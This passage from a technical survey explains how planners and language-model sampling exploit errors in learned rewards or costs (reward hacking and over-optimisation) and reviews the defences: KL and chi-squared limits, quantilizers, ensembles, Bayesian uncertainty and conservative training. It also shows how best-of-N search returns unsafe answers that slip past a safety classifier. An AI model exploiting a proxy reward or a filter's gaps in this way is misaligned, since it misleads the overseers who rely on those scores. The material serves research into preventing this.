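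The second bound comes from counting the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and choosing any other answer gains nothing on average (Section 3). The planner can therefore gain no more, on average, than it would from the best relevant compared answer. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant, and the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most s·√(2 log n). A slightly more careful argument replaces n with 1 + 2pM, which bounds the expected gain by s·√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

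Aouad and colleagues show that a planner can get close to these limits by choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, that ranks 774 answers completely. If all of them are relevant, choosing the top one gains about 3.2 standard deviations, compared with an upper bound of 5.2. For large M and K, the ratio of the bound to the gain shrinks to at most √2.

The law implies that additional comparisons bring small returns. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%, though the figure depends on p. With p = 0.01, the bound rises by 84%. The law also implies that a budget well beyond log(pM) nats is wasted, because the comparisons don't provide the information the planner would need to use it.

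In the model, the gain from extra search levels off but never falls, because the proof of attainability uses the posterior mean as the learned cost. Ordinary training does not produce a posterior mean, so the law describes how high the gain can peak but not what happens after the peak.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained smaller reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the judge's comparisons, then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192. For each smaller model, they recorded the highest true reward at any N, and they fitted a + b·f(M) to ten such peaks.

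| Reward model and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, error-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

With error-free labels, the curve in √(log M) had an R² (the share of the variation it explains) of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The noisy labels differed from the error-free ones in about a third of pairs. Replacing best-of-N with exponential tilting, a smoother kind of selection, hardly changed the fits.

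These results are good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root, because log M fits about as well with the smallest reward model. The fits also include an intercept a, so the 40% figure does not apply to them directly.

The theory may not explain the fit either. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. None of the test answers came from those prompts, so under the simplified model the gain should have been close to zero. The reward models must have gained by generalising from one answer to another, which the independence assumption rules out. The true rewards were also not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad answers than good ones on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

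A cost with few parameters, such as the quadratic σ of Krupa and colleagues, differs because each comparison constrains the scores of all trajectories at once.

### Stopping in time

The easiest restraint is to choose N, or the length of training, by checking true results. In the example above, an engineer who asked people to judge the options chosen at several values of N would settle on about 10.

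Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn this into an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of answers with both learned and true rewards, calculates the average true reward for each N, and finds where the slope is zero. HedgeTune doesn't need access to the language model, but it needs true rewards, perhaps from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use.

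They also state a theorem that would make the search for N easy, which is that as N increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the true value in the example were u − u^99 + u^99,999, so that the highest-scoring options were good after all, the average would rise to 0.82 at N = 10, fall to 0.10 at N = 1,000 and rise again to 0.91 at N = 1,000,000. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if the true value rises and then falls as the learned score improves.

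Soft best-of-N can also help. It draws N options and picks one at random, favouring those with better scores. In one simulation, Khalaf and colleagues made the learned reward misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about N = 50, soft selection with a well-chosen setting gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. With some badly trained reward models, the best setting ignored the score altogether.

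Language-model developers more often add a KL penalty during training. The planner then minimises the average learned cost plus β times the KL divergence. The exact solution is exponential tilting, which multiplies the source's probability of each option T by

exp(−σ(T)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A smaller β allows a harder search. As with any second term, the right β depends on the units of σ (Section 2).

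Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. With or without the penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from the original. The penalty raised the learned reward at a given distance without improving the true reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A KL limit still gives a guarantee for some error distributions. If the error in σ is normally distributed on the source's options with standard deviation e, the inequality in the proof above implies that its average on the planner's choices can shift by at most e·√(2K). When K is 5.9 nats, this bound is 3.4 standard deviations.

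The limit also blocks the gradient attack from Section 3, in which a planner moved each of 10,000 numbers by 0.1 in the right direction and lowered σ by 10. Suppose the source moves each number up or down by 0.1 at random. It would produce this exact pattern with probability 1 in 2^10,000, so a planner that always chose the pattern would have a divergence of 6,931 nats from the source. With a limit of 5.9 nats, the planner can lower σ by only about 0.34 on average.

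### When errors have heavy tails

The guarantee fails if very large errors are not rare enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the learned reward has a heavy tail on the source's options, some planners achieve an arbitrarily high average learned reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors, the true reward of these planners may be no better than the source's.

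For example, suppose σ overrates an option by more than x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. The standard deviation of this error is only 0.87, and errors above one million occur once in 10^18 options. A planner that chooses such an option one time in 10,000, and otherwise copies the source, raises the average error by about 150. Its KL divergence from the source is only 0.003 nats, because the huge probability ratio applies to so few of its choices. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, the same divergence would allow a rise of at most 0.07. The true value barely changes, since the planner copies the source 99.99% of the time.

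Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that bad planners exist within a small KL budget, but not that training finds them. When they examined two published reward models, the rewards for a chat model's answers looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would use over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by only 0.03, though a more powerful search might find worse cases.

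An engineer can also cap each option's score, which removes the heavy tail. Scoring options by their probability of beating a reference answer (Section 2) has this effect. The cap is harmful if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, where a large loss and a ruinous one would receive the same score.

Light tails are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are independent of the true value, and there is no limit to how good options can be, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit. This can fail when the errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, the true value is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error always averages zero but is large only for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for a very high learned reward then picks mediocre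 options with large errors, so the true value stays below about 1 even though much better options exist. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this kind explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues saw, since the reward models Kwa's group tested appeared to have light tails.

### Limits that cover rare options

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it rises only slightly when the planner makes a rare option common. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is stricter. It averages the squared ratio across the source's options, then subtracts 1. A ratio cap is also stricter, and forbids the planner from choosing any option more than, say, 1,000 times as often as the source does.

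Suppose the source produces a dangerous plan once in a million draws, and σ ranks that plan first. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats, a χ² of 499 and a maximum ratio of 1,000. A planner held to just one of these three numbers could choose the dangerous plan this often:

| Limit | Highest possible chance of choosing the dangerous plan |
|---|---|
| Ratio at most 1,000 | 0.1% |
| χ² at most 499 | 2.2% |
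| KL at most 5.9 nats | 48% |

In 2016 Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a planner built on the ratio cap. It ranks the source's options by learned cost and picks at random from the best fraction q, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the source. The expected amount of any harm that the learned cost leaves out is therefore at most 1/q times what the source would cause. This bound holds even if the learned cost is completely wrong. In the u − u^99 example, a quantilizer with q = 0.14 achieves an average true value of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for best-of-N sampling with the best choice of N. With q = 0.001 it achieves only 0.05, so q still needs tuning.

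A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on how safe its source of ordinary plans is. If one ordinary plan in 100 injures somebody, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has no useful bound, because it can make harmful plans up to 100 times as likely. The cap on this increase should also apply to whole runs, because allowing a factor of 10 at each of 30 steps allows a factor of up to 10^30 for the run.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what such limits can achieve when the learned reward is known to be accurate on average. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the source's answers to a prompt. Let C be the coverage coefficient of some better way of answering, defined as 1 plus the χ² divergence of that way of answering from the source. A large C means the source rarely gives those better answers. Huang and colleagues prove that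 no method can guarantee falling short of the better way of answering by less than about ¼·√C·ε.

Best-of-N generally cannot reach this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its shortfall is at most

C/N + √N·ε

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good answer. The second is the damage from errors and follows from the ratio cap. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so its mean squared error is at most N·ε² and its average error at most √N·ε. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at N ≈ 160, where it is 0.19. The corresponding limit √C·ε is 0.03. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases best-of-N does worse than this limit at every N, so the gap is not just a weakness of the proof.

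The difficulty is that N controls two things at once, how many good answers the planner sees and how strongly it trusts the score. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates them. It draws N answers, gives each a weight of

max(0, (reward − λ)/β)

and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. The algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1. This is the exact solution for a χ² penalty of strength β, and it matches the theoretical limit up to a constant when β is well chosen. Drawing more answers only makes the algorithm approximate the same distribution more closely. In the u − u^99 example, with u as the reward and β = 0.02, it achieves a true value of 0.84 for any large N, whereas best-of-N collapses.

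A χ² penalty also takes less computation to apply at this stage than a KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, drawing one sample from the χ² solution requires generating on the order of 20 answers, while the standard method for the KL solution can need e^20, or nearly 500 million.

The measured benefits of InferenceTimePessimism are modest. Huang and colleagues tested it with a small language model on school mathematics problems, using up to 8,192 answers per problem. With their weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With their strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Across their tasks, many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because they tuned β but not N. They suspect that tasks with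 only right and wrong answers favour best-of-N.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives another argument for the χ² penalty. Assuming only that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation r on the source's behaviour, it proves that a suitable χ² penalty guarantees an improvement in true reward. In a simple case, the learned reward z and the true reward v are each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the source. With a strong enough penalty, the planner multiplies the probability of each option by 1 + z/β. This raises the average of v from 0 to the source average of v·z/β, which is r/β. The true reward therefore improves whenever r is positive, whatever form the learned reward's errors take.

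This stops working when β is small enough for some of these weights to reach zero. In the u − u^99 example, the correlation is 0.97, but best-of-1,000 search gives much worse results than no search. So a high correlation on ordinary options justifies only a limited search.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty measures. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two controllers take in the same state, so if a slight turn of the steering wheel puts a car in the wrong lane, the penalty reflects only the turn. They instead compare the states and actions that each controller visits (its occupancy measure). In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in language-model training, this gave a higher true reward than the usual penalty. However, they estimate the divergence with another neural network, so the penalty has errors of its own.

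### Keeping trajectories near the data

A model predictive controller does not fit this framework directly. It always applies the one best plan it computes, which makes its KL divergence infinite from any source that spreads its probability over a continuous range of plans. Engineers therefore restrain it in other ways.

The oldest way to hold a planner back is to limit states and inputs, as in Section 1. These limits do not depend on σ. In the speed example of Section 3, where the learned cost was −s, a low enough speed limit kept the cart safe. But the engineer has to know where to set the limit, and a tight one can exclude good plans. For instance, a force limit based on the recordings would probably have slowed the fastest controllers in the second spring experiment.

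A softer restraint adds a penalty for plans unlike the recorded ones. If p(T) is an estimate of how likely the source is to produce T, the planner can minimise

σ(T) − β log p(T)

The minimum is the most probable plan under exponential tilting. In the speed example, suppose the recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the engineer approximates them by a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. With β = 0.1, the planner chooses a speed of 1.33, with a true cost of −1.1, better than any recorded run. With β = 0.02, it chooses 4.67, with a true cost of 5.5. With β = 1, it chooses 0.58 and gains almost nothing. The engineer can't determine which of these β values is right from the recorded comparisons.

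The penalty also gives the planner a second learned function to exploit. If p is a neural network that assigns a high probability to some impossible motion, a strong optimiser may find it. Sampling reduces this risk, since a generator rarely produces any particular mistake. The simplest version draws N whole trajectories from a generator trained on recorded runs and keeps the one with the lowest σ, so the best-of-N formulas apply. However, good plans may be very rare among the samples, especially for long tasks, where every part of the plan has to be good.

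Guided generation makes good samples more common. Diffuser, the planner from Section 3, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the gradient of the learned reward shifts the trajectory slightly. In the ideal case, this draws plans from the tilted distribution p(T)·exp(−σ(T)/β), which also solves the KL-penalised problem, and the guidance strength corresponds to 1/β.

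Guidance therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as KL limits. It makes the coordinated change of 10,000 numbers extremely unlikely, but offers little protection against a rare trajectory with an enormous error. In practice, guidance is also only approximate, and a strong gradient can push a half-finished plan into regions where the generator is unreliable. Engineers who use guidance should therefore check the finished plans against the known dynamics and limits.

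### Constraints that are themselves learned

Krupa and colleagues' controller stays within limits that an engineer wrote down. In other applications, a learned classifier screens out options it classes as unacceptable, and the planner minimises σ among the rest. Even a small error rate in this filter can matter, because the search also selects among the unacceptable options that the filter wrongly passes.

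*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this two-stage process, in which the planner draws N options, discards those the filter rejects and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. Suppose 1% of all draws are unsafe options that pass the filter and have a higher learned reward than any safe one. The planner then returns an unsafe option with probability at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. The filter and the reward model can both have tiny average errors, because they are wrong about so few options.

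Searching harder can make a planner more likely to return an unsafe option even when unsafe options don't look better on average. In a simulation, 39% of options were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The unsafe options had lower true rewards, but the errors in their learned rewards were five times as large. The chance of returning an unsafe option rose from about 2% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. Picking at random from the options that passed kept that chance near 2%.

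With real language models the effect was smaller and depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard, a published safety classifier, and used a second classifier to judge which answers were unsafe. With one reward model, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. Both reward models used the same answers and filter, so the difference came from how they ranked the unsafe answers the filter missed.

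A χ² limit also caps how often the planner returns an unsafe option here. If 1% of the options that pass the filter are unsafe, a planner with a χ² divergence of at most 1 from the passing options returns an unsafe one at most 11% of the time, for any N. But the limit can't remove unsafe options that the filter has already let through, and it can make results worse. With the second reward model, the χ²-limited planner returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than ordinary best-of-N, because the limit kept it from fully following a ranking that happened to favour safe answers.

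These results apply only to complete trajectories drawn independently from a fixed source, not to tree search or other planners that use early scores to decide where to look next. Wachi and colleagues did not test such planners, but suspect that they may find a filter's mistakes faster because the search is steered towards high scores.

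## Can a cost that admits its own uncertainty prevent exploitation?

Most of the limits in Section 5 do not depend on where σ is likely to be wrong. An engineer can also estimate how unreliable σ is for each option and add that estimate to the cost, so that uncertainty counts against an option. In experiments, this often delays over-optimisation and sometimes prevents it at every level of search tested. But it protects only against errors reflected in the uncertainty estimate, and the planner can still exploit an error that every plausible cost shares.

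### A probability of 0.5 does not mean ignorance

A probability near 0.5 means only that σ gives both options similar scores, so it doesn't measure how well the data supports the classifier's prediction. Two identical trajectories always get exactly 0.5, however much data the engineer has. A thousand votes that split evenly also lead to 0.5, and the engineer can be confident in that figure. When El Hasnaouy and colleagues looked for pairs on which their classifier was uncertain, nearly identical trajectories always came out as uncertain, so they added a term that favours pairs of trajectories that differ.

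The opposite mistake, being confident outside the range of the data, is more dangerous. In the speed example of Section 3, the recorded speeds lie between 0 and 1 and the learned cost is σ = −s. The classifier therefore gives a speed of 5 a 99% chance of being preferred to a speed of 0.4, although the true cost at 5 is far higher.

A measure of ignorance has to show how much σ(T) could change while σ still fits the comparisons. Writing u(T) for such a measure, the planner can minimise

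σ(T) + λ·u(T)

where λ sets the price of ignorance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also penalises disagreement among annotators, which it simulates with three synthetic ones. More comparisons would reduce the classifier's ignorance but not a real difference of opinion, so the two penalties need separate weights.

### Ensembles

The most common estimate comes from an ensemble. The engineer trains K costs that differ in their random starting weights, and measures how far they disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the usual formulas, the mean and the standard deviation:

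σ̄(T) = (1/K) Σ σ_k(T)

u(T) = √( Σ (σ_k(T) − σ̄(T))² / (K − 1) )

The planner then minimises σ̄ + λu. A stricter rule minimises the highest cost that any member gives.

The arbitrary shifts from Section 2 can distort the highest cost across ensemble members. Suppose one member gives plans A and B costs of 0 and 1, while another gives them 1 and 0. The highest cost is 1 for both plans, so they tie. Adding 10 to all of the second member's scores changes none of the preferences it predicts, but the highest costs become 11 and 10, and the second member's scores alone now determine the choice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. In control, an engineer could choose one reference plan and subtract each member's score for it from all of that member's scores.

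Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of people, and trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels. For best-of-N with N up to 12,500, they saw no over-optimisation under the worst-case rule or under a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean reward. Using the plain mean did lead to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

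With PPO training, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which hurt performance considerably. It may also be unnecessary to train several separate models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output layers on one shared network reached a true reward similar to that of three separate networks.

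Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks and were less optimistic. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained networks five times. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

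Pretraining mattered for the ensembles too. On a summarisation task, best-of-N summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. An ensemble of five reached 87.3% when its members shared their pretraining and 90% when they were pretrained separately. Plain averaging usually did about as well as the cautious rules. One likely reason is that a penalty changes the choice only when members disagree more about some options than about others.

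Training against an ensemble did not stop models from exploiting errors that all its members shared. About 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's training data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but a model trained for factual accuracy learned to write short ones with few numbers. A second judge, which had not been trained on the preference data, detected more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did.

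### When every member makes the same mistake

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between members. In the Section 3 example with 1,000 candidates, the best available true cost is −3.2, and planning with a single cost whose errors have standard deviation 1 achieves −2.3. Averaging five members with independent errors improves this to −3.0. If half of each member's error variance is common to all five, the result is −2.6. If all of it is common, the members agree perfectly, so u is zero and the result stays at −2.3.

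*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for planners with a KL penalty. As the number of members n grows, the true reward approaches what the planner would get if the members' average bias were the only error, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the members have no shared bias, that limit is the ideal result. But the bound is weak when the planner searches hard, because its constant can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest score and β is the weight on the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is nearly five billion.

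The spinning arm from Section 4 shows how members can disagree and still all be wrong. Its cost was the distance from the target in centimetres minus a small weight times the speed. Suppose three members learn weights of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, because speed correlated slightly with success in all their data. For an arm spinning at a speed of 1,000, 20 cm from the target, their costs are −20, −30 and −40. An arm at rest on the target costs 0 under all three. The three costs for spinning have mean −30 and standard deviation 10, so the planner chooses spinning unless λ exceeds 3. It also chooses spinning under the worst-case rule, because the highest of the three costs is still below 0.

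A gradient-based planner can also search for changes that lower every member's cost at once. In Section 3, a planner moved 10,000 numbers by 0.1 each and exploited meaningless weights of ±0.01 to lower σ by 10. Suppose five members have such weights with independent random signs. The planner can follow the majority sign for each number, which lowers the mean cost by about 3.75. Each member's own cost also falls by about 3.75, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 across the five. Averaging therefore weakens the attack, but the penalty for disagreement has almost no effect because the members' costs fall by nearly the same amount.

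Ensembles are more useful when the data fit more than one cost. In the water-carrying example from Section 4, chance determined whether the classifier learned to look for the goal or for calm water. Some members of an ensemble would probably learn one and some the other, so their disagreement would expose an agent that stops early to calm the water.

### Bayesian costs

A Bayesian method aims to represent every cost that fits, not just a handful of trained examples. The usual tool is the Laplace approximation. Suppose σ(T) = θ·φ(T), where φ(T) is a list of features of the trajectory. The engineer first trains θ as usual, then measures how sharply the training objective curves around the solution. If H is the matrix of these curvatures for the total loss, including the prior, the method treats θ as normally distributed with covariance H⁻¹. This gives

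u(T)² = φ(T)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(T)

Each comparison adds curvature only along the difference between its two options' features. If no pair varies a certain combination of features, uncertainty about that combination stays as large as it was before training.

The water example shows what this achieves. Let being at the goal lower the cost by a, and let calm water lower it by b. The two always occur together in the recorded runs, so the comparisons determine only their sum, say a + b = 4. If the engineer's prior for each is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, then b has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.1. Suppose the walk itself costs 3. Walking to the goal then has a known total cost of 3 − 4 = −1, while stopping at once costs −b, which averages −2. A planner that minimises the average cost stops at once. With λ = 1, stopping costs −2 + 2.1 = 0.1 and walking still costs −1,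 so the planner walks to the goal.

Engineers apply the approximation to a small part of a large network. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to the last layer after ordinary training and uses the result to choose which questions to ask people. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it to LoRA weights, a small set of trainable matrices added to the network. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), Bayesian reward models of this kind reduce over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling.

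The uncertainty covers only what the features express. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of their reward network's input features, a run that spilled the food gave the network the same input as one that did not. Any uncertainty computed from those features would also be the same for both.

### Penalising unfamiliar options

Another group of methods measures how unusual an option is, without asking how σ might be wrong about it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) justifies one such penalty with a short proof. Suppose the error in the score is linear in the features h, so that it equals Δ·h for some unknown Δ. Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the features on familiar answers. The mean squared error on those answers is then ΔᵀΣΔ. If this is at most B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for any answer,

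|Δ·h| ≤ √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

The last factor is large for unfamiliar combinations of features, even when each feature is within its usual range. If two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.99, an answer with features (2, 2) gets a factor of 2.0, and one with (2, −2) gets 28. But if the features vary independently, the factor depends only on how far each feature is from its mean. In the example with 10,000 numbers, the pattern that exploits σ gets exactly the same factor as a random pattern.

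Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a neural network to detect unfamiliar answers in best-of-N. Let h(T) be the values in a hidden layer of the reward model when it reads answer T. A second network, P, learns to predict h(T) on ordinary answers from the language model, which needs no labels. Its predictions should be worse for unusual answers, so the planner minimises

σ(T) + λ‖P(T) − h(T)‖²

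They trained P on answers to problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. They then tested the method on other GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers at N = 512, with the highest accuracy at any N up to 512 in brackets.

| Test | Learned reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
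|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from a hard search. However, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding unusual answers, and the learned reward contributed little or did harm. Part of the benefit may come from ruling out badly formatted answers. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required final line, and the penalty lowered it to 996th.

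The choice of h mattered. When P predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden layer, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A more accurate P did slightly worse, apparently because it could predict unusual answers too.

Yu and colleagues criticise InferenceTimePessimism (Section 5) for holding back all unusual answers equally, whether or not σ is wrong about them. Their own penalty doesn't depend on whether σ is wrong either, since P learns nothing about which answers are good. Their proof that the penalty beats best-of-N assumes that the learned reward is exactly right within a familiar set of features and that nothing outside that set affects the true reward. Under those assumptions, unfamiliar features can't improve an answer, so avoiding them doesn't lower the true reward.

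### Training the cost to be pessimistic

An engineer can train σ to give high costs to the options a planner would exploit, instead of adding a penalty afterwards. Trabucco and colleagues do this for engineering designs with conservative objective models.

1. Take a recorded design x₀, whose measured cost is y.
2. Run the optimiser on the current model, taking 50 gradient steps from x₀ towards lower predicted cost, to reach a design x′.
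3. Adjust the model to reduce (σ(x₀) − y)² + α[σ(x₀) − σ(x′)].

The first term fits the model to the measurement. The second raises the predicted cost of the design that the optimiser found and lowers that of the recorded one. Throughout training, the optimiser searches for new designs whose cost the model underestimates, and further updates correct those predictions. To produce a final design, the engineer starts from the best recorded design and again runs the optimiser for 50 steps, because training corrects underestimates only within that distance. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α and some assumptions about the network, the predicted cost of the designs found this way is on average no lower than their true cost.

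In the speed example, suppose the model is σ = −s + bs³ and b starts at 0. The optimiser chooses the speed limit of 5, and training then raises b. At b = 0.1 the cost is lowest at a speed of 1.8, and at b = 1/3 it is lowest at 1, the fastest recorded speed. The weight α determines how far b rises. Training would raise b in the same way even if −s were the true cost, because the procedure has no information about speeds above 1.

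Trabucco and colleagues tested the conservative method on seven design problems. Its average normalised score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient search on an ordinary model, 0.829 for the worst case of an ensemble and 0.852 for an ensemble's mean. The gains came mainly from problems where ordinary gradient search failed. In designing a four-legged robot's body, for example, ordinary search scored 0.293, while the best recorded design scored 0.565. The conservative method beat the best recorded design on every problem, but it scored slightly lower than ordinary search on a DNA-binding task, at 0.945 compared with 0.977. These scores are for the best of 128 proposed designs, picked using the true objective, so an engineer who can build only one design should expect a worse result.

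Two later methods try to make the model less erratic. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) trains it with noise added to the designs and small worst-case changes to its weights. Before each search step, it also adjusts the weights to flatten the model around the current design while keeping the prediction there nearly unchanged. RoMA came first on four of six tasks and second on the other two, but its average score of 1.705 was barely above the runner-up's 1.687.

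*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how strongly the average prediction responds to small changes in the model's weights. If the true function corresponds to weights close to the learned ones, a model with low sensitivity must make predictions close to the truth. Dao and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.6% from adding this limit to existing methods. They object that conservative objective models are cautious only in the region that a few gradient steps can reach.

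Smoothness should help against the 10,000 tiny weights, because their effect depends on a steep combined gradient. It helps less with the cart, because σ = −s is already as smooth as possible and still leads the planner to choose top speed.

All three methods learn from numerical measurements, which a preference dataset lacks. The conservative term would still be easy to reuse, because it depends only on the difference between two scores and so doesn't change when a constant is added to both. An engineer could combine it with the cross-entropy loss on comparisons. This would train the classifier as if people preferred recorded designs to whatever the optimiser finds, which will sometimes be false.

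Design methods that learn by ranking are a closer match. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) trains the surrogate to order designs instead of predicting their values. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that success depends more on ranking near-optimal designs above poor ones than on predicting values accurately. They also show that in some conditions no method limited to existing data can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. Ranking losses therefore do not solve the coverage problem, and even these methods start from measured designs.

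### Planning against the worst plausible cost

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism directly to comparisons of trajectories. Their method, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), learns both the cost and the dynamics from recorded data. It first finds the best-fitting cost σ̂ and dynamics f̂. It then looks for a policy π that does well under the worst plausible alternatives. In terms of costs, the objective is

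min over π, max over σ and f: J(π; σ, f) − J_ref(σ) − λ₁E₁(σ) − λ₂E₂(f)

J is the average cost of the policy's trajectories, and J_ref is the average cost of a reference set, usually the recorded trajectories. E₁ measures how far σ departs from the best fit, σ̂, by averaging the absolute difference between σ(A) − σ(B) and σ̂(A) − σ̂(B) over the recorded pairs (A, B). E₂ is the corresponding measure for the dynamics f. The algorithm repeatedly finds the worst σ and f for the current policy, then shifts the policy towards actions that do better under them.

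Subtracting J_ref is necessary because E₁ depends only on differences between scores, so the search for the worst cost could otherwise add a large constant to every score without changing E₁. After the subtraction, the objective measures how much worse the policy might be than the recorded behaviour. A negative value means the policy is an improvement even in the worst case considered.

Suppose the cart has two plausible costs, σ̂ = −s and the true cost, −s + 0.1s³, and the recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cubic cost then has an E₁ of 0.03. A larger λ₁ makes the planner less pessimistic. With λ₁ = 10, it accounts for the cubic cost and chooses a speed of 1.8, the true optimum. With λ₁ = 100, it chooses 3.1, where the true cost is about −0.1. With λ₁ = 1,000, the penalty for departing from σ̂ is so large that the planner effectively uses σ̂ alone and chooses 5.

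Wang and Zhou prove a bound on how far MCP falls short of any comparison policy. Apart from constants and the error from stopping the algorithm early, the part due to the cost is

C_R · √(log(size of the class of costs) / N)

for N comparisons. The coverage coefficient C_R is the largest possible ratio of two errors. The numerator is a candidate cost's average error when it compares the policy's trajectories with the reference ones, and the denominator is its average error on pairs like those in the data. In the cart example, C_R is 2.5 for a speed of 1, about 19 for 1.8 and 416 for 5. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of C_R, so guaranteeing a result close to that of speed 5 takes about 28,000 times as many as for speed 1.

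The proof assumes that the true cost and dynamics are among the candidates. The dynamics term in its bound also includes a coefficient for the policies that the algorithm passes through during training, so the bound weakens if the data cover those policies poorly, even if they cover the comparison policy well.

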